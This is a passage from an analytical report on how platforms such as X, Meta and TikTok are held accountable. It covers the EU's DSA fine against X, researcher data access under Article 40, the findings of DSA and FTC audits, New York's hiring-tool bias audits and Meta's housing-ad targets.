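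In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. In *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the Commission attributes €45 million to X's misleading blue "verified" checkmarks, €35 million to defects in its advertising library and €40 million to its obstruction of researchers. Fabbri (2026) points out in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission usually keeps the evidence from its DSA investigations confidential. But a committee of the US House of Representatives released this decision in January 2026, and the Commission published it some months later.

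X handled researchers' applications for API access badly. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X granted none in the first five months and only 4.7% in May 2024, though it could have had good reasons for some of the rejections. X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It also rejected researchers for being outside the EU, which the law does not allow. Anyone could buy equivalent access for $5,000 a month, which weakens X's argument that the data was too sensitive to share.

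The Commission also ruled that X could not ban qualified researchers from scraping. To study how a feed responds to a user's behaviour, researchers have to vary the behaviour and watch the feed, and X's API did not let them do this. They also need an independent copy of public data to check the API's quality, and X admitted that its API did not match everything visible on the site.

X objected that open scraping would help commercial data collectors and hostile governments, and would cost it sales of paid access. The Commission answered that X could exempt only qualified researchers and use technical checks to keep everyone else out. X said it would consider requests from researchers but had received none. The Commission considered having to ask an undue delay, and thought the lack of requests suggested that X's process had put people off. Researchers may also have stayed away because they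 expected a refusal or did not want to draw attention to their work.

X had a better argument about the evidence on rejected applications. It pointed out that the Commission had chosen to look closely at rejections that seemed especially flawed. Those cases can show that X made mistakes, but not how often. The finding on scraping does not depend on a sample, because X's written terms banned it. X also complained that the Commission had not yet issued detailed rules on researcher access. The Commission did not accept this as an excuse, but it reduced the fine because the law was new.

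### The appeal and what X has agreed to change

X and Musk are asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports that Musk brought one case, X.AI Holdings another, and X Internet Unlimited Company and X Holdings a third jointly. X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" in a statement quoted in The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*.

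EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists the eight grounds in the X.AI Holdings case. In three of them, the company disputes that it is liable for X's conduct at all, and in another it alleges that the Commission denied it a fair procedure. In three more, it argues that the Commission misread the DSA's rules on deceptive design, advertising libraries and researcher access. In the last, it challenges the fine, partly because the fine covers a period before X.AI Holdings existed.

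On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to support X and Musk in the other two cases. It objects mainly to the Commission's authority over American companies and over Musk personally, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The court has not yet decided the cases. If it decides them on those grounds, it might never rule on whether platforms can ban researchers from scraping. A Commission spokesperson said it had "a lot of evidence" and would defend the decision in court, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US*.

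According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has agreed to improve its advertising library, give eligible researchers free access to public data and process their applications faster. Its terms will also no longer prohibit these researchers from scraping. X must make these changes by mid-January 2027 and then submit an independent audit of them. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it in July 2026 after clarifying several points.

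Researchers may still be unable to finish their work under the new terms. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X promised only to remove the contractual ban and could still block scraping by technical means. Marsh and Seiling read the decision as allowing qualified researchers to start scraping without permission. But if X blocks them, they would have to show that they qualify before continuing, and those studying an election could miss its most important days while they waited.

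## What do researchers gain from the company's own data?

A platform's own records show what every user saw, clicked and shared, while test accounts and volunteers provide only small samples. The records also cover things users never see, such as the results of internal experiments. For years, researchers could see this data only when a company chose to share it. EU law now lets researchers demand it, but by mid-September 2026 nobody had obtained data that way.

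### Facebook's missing users

Social Science One, the best-known voluntary scheme, began in 2018 as a partnership between Facebook and academics led by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. Its main dataset covered 38 million web addresses that people had shared on Facebook, according to the Charles Koch Foundation, one of the project's funders. For each address, researchers received counts of views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by users' age, gender, country and, in the US, political leaning.

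Facebook added random noise to some of the counts to protect users, according to its *Private environment data tables*. This method, called differential privacy, keeps the published figures much the same whether or not any one person's actions are included. The noise can hide the true count for a single link but largely cancels out across many. If each click count is off by about 40, the count for a link with 50 clicks is of little use, but the total for 10,000 such links is off by about 40 × √10,000, or 4,000 clicks out of 500,000.

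Averaging does not help when a whole group of people is missing. On 10 September 2021, Facebook announced that its US data had left out everyone with no detectable political leaning, about half of its American users. Researchers had been using the data for two years by then, as Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the problem. According to Feinberg in The Independent, he compared the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. Those figures came from a report that Facebook had released only that August, so earlier users of the dataset could not have made the same comparison.

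King said the flawed data had gone to at least 110 researchers and the damage ranged from little or none to serious, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. The damage would have depended on the research question. A study comparing liberals with conservatives still had both groups, but a study of Americans in general was missing half of them.

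Jennifer Allen and colleagues had published a paper using the data weeks before the announcement. Their *Addendum to: Research note* (2022) repeats the analysis with corrected data. Fake news made up 10% of clicks in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected data. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence against deliberate manipulation.

Allen and colleagues also had independent data from the research firm Nielsen, which records the browsing of a panel of people. In that data, the figure for the links in Facebook's dataset was also 7%, which supports the correction. But the figure for all links, including those that few people had shared, was only 2.5%. Facebook had openly limited its dataset to links with at least 100 public shares, and this limit distorted the results more than the hidden error did. Researchers can allow for a documented limit, but only after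 noticing how much it matters.

### The 2020 election experiments

Meta gave academics much deeper access for a set of studies of the 2020 US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 outside academics, who worked with Meta's researchers. The academics registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' content. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds, but its staff handled the raw data.

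Researchers mainly gained the ability to run experiments on the real service. Andrew Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months from late September 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithmic feed. This group spent less time on the apps. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but about two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

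Other experiments in the project gave similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Among 23,377 users, this had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including polarisation. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom left the platform for six weeks before the election. The effects on polarisation were close to zero.

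Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) analysed observational data covering 208 million American Facebook users. They found that liberals and conservatives saw largely different political news, and that most stories Meta's fact-checking partners had rated false circulated in a part of the network with an almost entirely conservative audience.

These results are strong evidence about the effects of changing one person's feed for a few weeks or months. They can't show what years of use had already done, or what would happen if Facebook changed everyone's feed and publishers adapted. Meta's public statements went further. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, presented the experiments as adding to evidence that the key features of Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

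Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison independently observed the project. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not consider the arrangement a model for future work. Meta had decided that the project would happen and influenced what it could cover, and the academics relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Even if they answered their chosen questions honestly, they could miss one that only an insider would have thought to ask.

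A dispute in 2024 showed why that dependence matters. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that while the experiment with chronological feeds was running, Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using Facebook's dataset of shared links, they showed that views of untrustworthy news had fallen while the changes were in force.

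The emergency changes affect the comparison because they applied to the algorithmic feed, which served as the baseline. Suppose 5% of posts in the chronological feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 4% in the ordinary algorithmic feed and 3% in the emergency version. The experiment would find that switching to a chronological feed raises the share by two-thirds, when in normal times it would rise by a quarter. Readers might then overestimate how much Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

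Guess and colleagues stood by their results, replying that their paper described a particular period and had warned that findings might differ at other times. That is a fair defence of the measurements, but readers could not learn from a general warning that the company had changed the baseline partway through, or in which direction this might push the result. The finding on attitudes is also about the unusual algorithm of late 2020, although Bagchi and colleagues did not show that it would have been different under the normal one.

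### A legal right to ask

Voluntary access has since shrunk. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Under Article 40(4) of the DSA, researchers can get non-public data with a regulator's approval instead of the company's. The European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), took effect on 29 October 2025.

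Applicants must belong to a research organisation such as a university, though it can be outside the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions they must meet. Five largely match the conditions for public data under Article 40(12), such as independence from commercial interests. The other two are the affiliation and a commitment to publish the results free of charge. Journalists and campaigners who don't belong to a research organisation can't use this route, though some may qualify for public data.

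The Commission's rules list examples of data that researchers may request, including records of what individual users saw, the data used to personalise recommendations, the results of tests of new features, and archives of moderated posts. A researcher could use such data to check whether a change that a platform advertised as protecting teenagers had reduced the number of harmful videos they saw.

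The national authority in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application. For most of the largest platforms, this is Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can also apply through the authority in their own country, but its assessment is only advisory. The deciding authority has 80 working days to refuse the application or send the platform a formal request, and can extend the deadline if it gives reasons. The request sets out which data the platform must provide, by when and in what form.

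A platform can object that it does not have access to the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If the platform cites a security or confidentiality risk, the authority must consider how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards would prevent it. Under the Commission's rules, commercial interests can justify a more secure form of access but not an automatic refusal.

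If the authority rejects the objection, the platform has five working days to propose mediation at its own expense. The authority can decline. If it accepts, the two sides have up to 20 working days to start mediation and 40 more to finish. If they fail to agree, the authority's decision stands. Either side can go to court at any point. Even without extensions or court cases, the full process can take nearly eight months. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, warned that researchers on short contracts might get the data only after their funding had ended.

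### What has happened to the first requests

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications, which they and a colleague submitted on the day the Commission's portal opened in October 2025. They wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and asked for data including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator told them they had failed five of the seven conditions.

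One of the five was proof that they were researchers. All three worked at Dutch universities, but they had submitted documents in a language that the Irish regulator doesn't accept. They had also said too little about data security, why they needed the data, and what they would publish. Two of them had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 would work, so better general knowledge of the law would probably not have saved the application. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation, and advise others to involve their university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start.

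By 19 May 2026, the national authorities had received 49 applications, most of them for data from social media companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission said that authorities were assessing the applications, though any filed before mid-January would already have passed the 80-day mark. Four months later, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that none had been approved, as Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. She said that authorities went through several rounds of questions with applicants before even considering approval.

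No applications had been approved, so no platform had received a formal request. The delay so far has come from vetting and inexperienced applicants, so it is weak evidence of how platforms will respond to requests. Ireland's regulator also handles most of the work for the EU. Careful vetting is reasonable when applicants want records of what individuals watched, but a researcher studying an election can't wait a year for an answer.

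### Noticing what the company left out

Under Article 40(4), the company still extracts the data. A vetted researcher could therefore receive a dataset with half the users missing, as researchers using Social Science One did. The regulator decides who may have the data, but the researcher has to check whether it is complete.

It helps researchers to know what data a company holds. The Commission's rules require platforms to publish catalogues of data that researchers can request, but the catalogues do not have to be complete, and Weller called the existing ones highly superficial. GESIS is preparing a public monitor of them. Researchers may request data that a catalogue omits, but they first have to guess that it exists. Van de Kerkhof notes that if the platform denies having the data, neither the researcher nor the regulator has much opportunity to verify the denial.

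A company's other products sometimes suggest what data it holds. If a platform lets advertisers target people who seem likely to buy a car, it must have data from which it infers this. The platform could still argue that such inferences fall outside the law. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Commission's detailed rules nor the DSA defines "data", and argues that companies exploit this by reading the word narrowly, as ready-made, anonymised statistics.

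Platforms must also supply documentation, such as change logs and codebooks that explain each variable. Readers of the election experiments would have learned about Facebook's emergency measures from a good change log. Documentation helps less when the company hasn't noticed a mistake, because its staff will describe the dataset they meant to produce. Facebook's researchers believed they were supplying data on all US users, and that is presumably how a codebook written at the time would have described the data.

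Researchers can detect such mistakes by comparing the company's data with donated data. Suppose a platform supplies individual records and a researcher looks for ten volunteers among them, with their consent. If half of all users are missing at random, the chance of finding all ten is about one in a thousand. But Facebook's missing users were not missing at random. People who volunteer for a study of politics probably tend to follow politics, and if nine in ten such volunteers were in the data, the researcher would find all ten about 35% of the time and overlook the problem. The volunteers therefore need to include the kinds of people the company might have missed.

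Privacy protection can make this check harder. Researchers can't look for individual volunteers in a table of noisy totals, and they need an agreed way to identify volunteers in records without names. They can still compare totals, as Giglietto did, but small differences are hard to interpret. If Allen and colleagues had seen 10% in Facebook's original data and 7% in the Nielsen panel, they could reasonably have suspected that the panel was unrepresentative.

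Researchers can reduce the risk of relying on incomplete or incorrect data by requesting overlapping data from the start. A researcher who requests individual viewing records could also request the platform's daily totals, preferably ones that a different team calculates for another purpose. If the records add up to only half the total, the researcher can ask the regulator about that discrepancy. This comparison would not reveal an error that affected both sources. A company could also alter a dataset between two requests, but researchers could detect the change if the company had published a cryptographic commitment to the first version.

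### Privacy and trade secrets

The privacy objection to researcher access is serious. Viewing histories can reveal someone's health, religion or sexuality, and removing names may not be enough to hide their identity. Most people in the data will not have agreed to take part in a study. Cambridge Analytica obtained its Facebook data through an academic, so working at a university does not guarantee good conduct.

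While the rules were being drafted, platforms argued that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell data. This is a good answer when researchers want the same public posts that customers can buy, but a weaker one for private viewing histories, which are more sensitive.

Van de Kerkhof is also concerned about universities outside the EU, which may be subject to weaker privacy law or to political pressure. A government could use a university to obtain information about Europeans. An earlier draft of the Commission's rules would have required the national authority to consult a privacy regulator, but the final version makes this optional. The authority can take extra time if it suspects a risk to EU security, though the rules include no guidance on how to weigh that risk.

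The main safeguard is control over where the analysis takes place. For less sensitive data, the authority may let the platform send researchers a copy. For more sensitive data, it can require a secure processing environment, where researchers log in under their own names and analyse the data without receiving a copy. The environment's operator must limit them to the approved data, record their access and provide enough computing power for the project. The platform can't restrict standard analytical tools unless the authority has included those restrictions in the request.

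The rules allow either the platform or a third party to run the secure environment. A platform that runs it could see what its critics are investigating, so a third party seems the better choice when a study might embarrass the company. A third party would protect users' privacy equally well without giving the platform early notice of the findings.

Trade secrets need similar protection. Confidentiality agreements and secure environments can keep the details of ranking and moderation from competitors and spammers, as long as researchers remain free to publish their conclusions. The EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to the DSA's rules for very large platforms, and Peers reports that an appeal is under way.

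These safeguards also make research harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi note that vetted researchers will not be able to share their data with anyone outside the team, so reviewers may have to trust an analysis they can't repeat. Another team could apply for the same data, since authorities must publish a summary of every request they send. But the second team would have to go through the whole vetting process, and by then the platform might have deleted some of the records.

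## What have compulsory independent audits found?

Auditors usually see internal records that outside researchers can't, and authorities have required companies to undergo audits in at least four cases. The findings depended heavily on what the auditors had to test against. Auditors under the DSA test dozens of legal duties, many of them loosely worded. The assessors whom the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Facebook to hire tested the company's own privacy programme. New York City makes employers publish a precise measure of bias in their hiring software but sets no pass mark. Only the reviewer of Meta's housing ads, under a 2022 court settlement, had both a precise measure and a target.

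### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the DSA requires yearly audits of whether a service meets its duties under the act and any voluntary codes it has joined. For each obligation, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or states that it cannot reach one. If the auditor is not satisfied, it must recommend changes, and the company must either make them or explain why it won't.

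Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the first nineteen audit reports, which the companies published in late 2024. Her counts for seven of the services were:

| Service | Auditor | Met | Partly met | Not met | No conclusion: under investigation | No conclusion: too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | FTI Consulting | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
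| YouTube | EY | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TikTok | KPMG | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Facebook | EY | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| AliExpress | KPMG | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Booking.com | Deloitte | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |

Wikipedia was the only one of the nineteen audited services without an adverse finding. Deloitte found that Booking.com met 33 of its 80 applicable obligations and failed 17, but lacked the evidence to decide the other 30. Across all nineteen services, auditors reached no conclusion on 110 of 1,305 applicable obligations.

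These counts are a poor way to rank companies. They give the duty to publish a contact address the same weight as a duty to protect children. They also depend on how many obligations the auditor was willing to judge. X met 87% of its obligations and Facebook 71%, but EY had declined to judge Facebook's compliance with 14 obligations because the European Commission was investigating it. Of the obligations that the auditors did judge, Facebook met 90% and X 89%.

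KPMG, an accounting firm that audits some of the platforms, seems to contradict Zornetta on Wikipedia. Its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) states that every first-round report contained remarks. The two probably just categorized the conclusions differently. KPMG classed 72% of first-round conclusions as positive, 17% as positive with comments and 11% as negative. In Zornetta's full table, 89% of the decided obligations were met and 11% were partly met or not met. Her "met" column therefore appears to include conclusions with comments, and Wikipedia probably received some of those.

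Three large accounting firms carried out 17 of the 19 audits. EY did ten, Deloitte four and KPMG three. Zornetta credits EY with nine, but the services she lists for it add up to ten, and a count of nine would leave one of the 19 without an auditor. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, also gives a total of 17 for the three firms.

### What the auditors tested

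The clearest findings came from checks on figures and records. When Deloitte applied Zalando's methods to Zalando's internal data, the results differed from the figures in the company's transparency report. EY found that YouTube had sent 14% of its moderation records to the DSA database after its own four-day deadline. Deloitte could not tell whether LinkedIn's transparency report was accurate, because the company had no list of the steps and systems used to produce it.

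But Zornetta found that few auditors systematically compared a company's transparency report with its entries in the DSA database. For example, FTI concluded that X had fully met its duty to submit records to the database, although X's report listed 19,828 automated moderation actions and its database entries showed none. FTI seems to have checked that X was sending records, but not whether they matched X's report.

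Auditors had more trouble with Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert reviewed all nineteen reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a risk assessment process existed and whether the paperwork was in order. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out these assessments, but did not say whether any particular launch had needed one. A company could pass such a check with a well-documented assessment that missed the main danger.

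Companies also supplied many of the definitions used to audit them. The DSA requires platforms to let users choose between recommender systems through an option that is "directly and easily accessible", but does not define the phrase. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, Pinterest told its auditor that this meant a pop-up at first and then a setting two clicks away. Snap defined "easily accessible" as available to all users, which a setting five menus deep would satisfy. TikTok passed, but its definition is blacked out in the published report, so readers cannot tell what standard it met.

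The tests varied as much as the definitions. YouTube's auditor changed the recommendation settings and compared the results before and after, which is direct evidence that the settings work. Facebook's auditor interviewed managers, read documentation and looked at a sample change to a recommender system. EY audited both services, as well as Pinterest and Snapchat, so differences between firms' methods can't be the only cause of the variation. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found similar variation in how the reports on eight platforms covered the labelling of influencers' paid posts.

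### Why X's auditor and the Commission disagreed

FTI also concluded that X was giving researchers the access to public data that the DSA requires. The Commission had already provisionally accused X of breaching this duty, and later fined it partly for that breach. FTI based its conclusion on a review of X's internal processes. The Commission examined X's terms of service, which banned scraping, and the outcomes for researchers who applied for access, almost all of whom X had rejected.

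A company can have an application form, written criteria and staff to apply them, and still turn away people who qualify. An auditor who checks only that the process exists could pass the company in good faith. To test the outcome, the auditor would need to check a random sample of rejected applications against the conditions in the law. The ban on scraping was even easier to find, because it was in X's public terms.

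FTI was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on the management of systemic risks, so it was not lenient in general. It reported that X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but failed to produce it. X also refused a live discussion of its moderators' qualifications. FTI cut back its planned tests of X's recommender system because the experts it needed were unavailable.

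X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which reached no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Auditors following the same guidance had given no opinion on systemic risks for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round.

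The group's reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. That fear is reasonable, given what happened to FTI's conclusion on researcher access. But an auditor could report what it tested and found, and add that the Commission might have other evidence. If auditors give no conclusion, the audit provides no verdict in the cases where the Commission already suspects a problem.

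### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

KPMG's analysis of the second round covers 23 reports, published in late 2025. The share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG has an interest in the system appearing to work. The percentages also exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so X's negative results on systemic risks dropped out of the count when BDO declined to judge the same duties.

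Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, about the same proportion as the year before, because under the Commission's rules a single failed obligation is enough. Even these opinions were inconsistent. BDO gave X a negative one because so many Commission investigations were under way, although it had failed X on no individual obligation. In the same situation, EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion.

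Some results got worse. The share of negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% for Article 16(5), which requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every obligation in the article, so a few failures may have had an outsized effect on the percentage.

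No auditor recorded a failure on researcher access in the second round. The reports came out shortly before the Commission announced its fine on X.

Companies were still publishing their 2026 reports at the start of December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. According to KPMG, the guidelines call for age verification on high-risk content and do not accept self-declared ages. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and found for the second year in a row that Pornhub had failed to protect minors. The guidelines should make it easier for other auditors to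 reach such a conclusion, though FTI first did so when the guidelines were still new.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In a 2012 settlement over claims that Facebook had misled users about privacy, the FTC required the company to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years for twenty years. The assessor had to certify that Facebook's controls worked well enough to provide reasonable assurance of protecting users' information. Facebook described its own controls, since the order did not list any, and the accounting firm PwC tested them.

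During this period, an academic's personality quiz app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never installed it. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, in breach of Facebook's rules. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, when The Guardian reported it. PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 still concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were operating effectively.

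PwC may have been right about the controls it tested. Suppose one control is that every app developer must accept terms that forbid passing on users' data. An auditor who samples 50 developers and finds that all of them accepted the terms would pass the control, even though it does nothing to stop a developer from accepting the terms and then ignoring them. The auditor would discover this only by asking what developers did with the data, or whether Facebook ever checked. The order required the assessor to explain why the controls were appropriate for a company like Facebook, but it gave no test for judging whether they were.

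In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, alleging among other things that it had not screened developers before giving them access to large amounts of user data. The new settlement gave the FTC a say in choosing the assessor and required assessors to gather and test their own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers told them. The next assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The FTC cited these findings in 2023 when it proposed further restrictions, which Meta contested. The stricter rules probably helped Protiviti find the problems, but it was also a different firm from the previous assessor, and a scandal had already shown where to look.

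### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 gives auditors a much more exact task. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose between job applicants or candidates for promotion to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

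impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break other laws against discrimination.

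Few employers have published the documents that New York City's Local Law 144 requires of those using automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or outweigh other factors, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law.

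Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may treat groups similarly, but employers with worse results had good reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If those 40 stay silent, the public will see only the 60 good results, even if every auditor calculated correctly. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study by Lara Groves and colleagues based on interviews with people working under the law, also found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors.

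The city has done little to find employers that should have published an audit. In December 2025, the New York State comptroller reported that the city agency that enforces the law had examined 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made about hiring tools, so some complaints may not have reached the agency. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them.

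### Targets for Meta's housing ads

In June 2022, Meta settled a US Justice Department lawsuit alleging that its algorithms used traits such as race and sex to decide who saw housing ads. An advertiser might target every adult in a city and still reach mostly white users, because the delivery algorithm chooses which of those adults see the ad. Meta agreed to build a system to reduce such differences between the targeted audience and the people who see the ad, and in January 2023 Meta and the department agreed on numerical targets.

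The measure, called variance, compares the people who were eligible to see an ad with those to whom Meta showed it. If eᵢ is a group's share of the eligible audience and aᵢ is its share of the ad's impressions (the times Meta displayed it), then:

variance = ½ × Σ |aᵢ − eᵢ|

Suppose the eligible audience is 60% white, 20% Black and 20% Hispanic, and the impressions are 68%, 15% and 17%. The differences are 8, 5 and 3 percentage points, so the variance is half their sum, or 8%. Meta would have to move 8% of the impressions between groups to match the eligible audience. Meta does not ask American users their race, so it estimates it statistically from information such as surnames and where people live.

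Meta had until the end of 2023 to bring the variance to 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of the housing ads covered, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81.0%. In the remaining ads, the variance could exceed 10% by any amount. Guidehouse, a consulting firm acting as outside reviewer, checked the results and reported that Meta was meeting its targets. The settlement was due to run until June 2026 under court supervision.

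Outside researchers have since tested the system by buying ads. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Basileal Imana and colleagues found that the system reduced variance. This is useful support for Guidehouse's conclusion because the researchers used only tools available to any advertiser. But they also found that the system raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

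They also criticised the measure because it counts impressions instead of people. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see an ad, and Meta shows it once each to 500 men and five times each to 100 women. Each group accounts for 500 impressions, so the variance is zero, although five times as many men saw the ad. Meta could also reduce variance by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to anyone new. Guidehouse could therefore report accurately that Meta had met every target without establishing that housing ads had reached more people.

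### Would measurable standards improve the audits?

According to the auditors, the DSA results were weak because nobody had defined what they were supposed to test. In its Facebook report, EY wrote that many obligations needed "the audited provider's own legal determination, benchmark and/or definition of ambiguous terms". The DSA also requires reasonable assurance, and Zornetta notes that auditors had few precedents for giving such strong assurance on anything this hard to measure. An auditor can't be highly confident that a platform has reduced risks to public debate "effectively" if nobody has decided how to measure the reduction.

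This is a good defence of the cautious conclusions on systemic risks. It also helps to explain why auditors accepted the companies' definitions, since they would otherwise have had to invent their own and apply them to a client that had never seen them. It doesn't excuse a failure to compare two sets of published figures. X had reported 19,828 automated actions in one set and none in the other, and FTI needed no new definition to notice this. FTI also reached negative conclusions on systemic risks under the same vague law, which suggests that auditors could sometimes identify clear failures without an agreed benchmark.

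New York's experience is good evidence that a precise measure is not enough. Its auditors know what to calculate, but the law sets no minimum result and lets employers decide whether they need an audit. Meta's settlement specified the company, the type of ad, the measure, the target and the deadline, and a court could enforce it. Any of these features might account for the clearer results. The settlement also dealt with one problem at one company, while a DSA auditor may have to examine more than eighty obligations in a single year. Because the four cases differ in so many ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of a measurable standard.

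Precise targets also have a drawback, because companies will work towards whatever the targets measure. If the Commission defined "easily accessible" as two clicks from the home screen, a platform could put the option two clicks away under a confusing label. An auditor's test of whether ordinary users can find and use the option would be harder to game than a click count. The Knight-Georgetown Institute accepts that some experimentation was useful in the first years, and wants common definitions only for the most important terms.

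Some improvements require no new targets. Zornetta proposes requiring platforms to explain how the totals in their transparency reports correspond to their entries in the DSA database, and requiring auditors to check that the two agree.

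## What can a regulator find out that an auditor cannot?

A regulator can demand evidence that a company would rather not share, and can punish the company for refusing or lying. The DSA obliges platforms to cooperate with their auditors, but an auditor can do little about a refusal except report it, as FTI did when X would not discuss its moderators' qualifications. The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), which covers large search engines as well as services where users post content, gives Britain's regulator, Ofcom, powers similar to the European Commission's.

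| Power | DSA | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Written demands for information | Articles 40 and 67 | Sections 100 to 102 |
| Orders to preserve documents | Article 72 | Only after a child's death |
| Explanations of algorithms | Articles 40, 69 and 72 | Section 100 |
| Interviews | Article 68, with consent; Article 69, during inspections | Section 106, compulsory |
| Inspection of premises | Article 69 | Section 107 and Schedule 12 |
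| Live tests | No separate power | Section 100 |
| Appointed experts | Article 72 | Section 104 |

### From written questions to live tests

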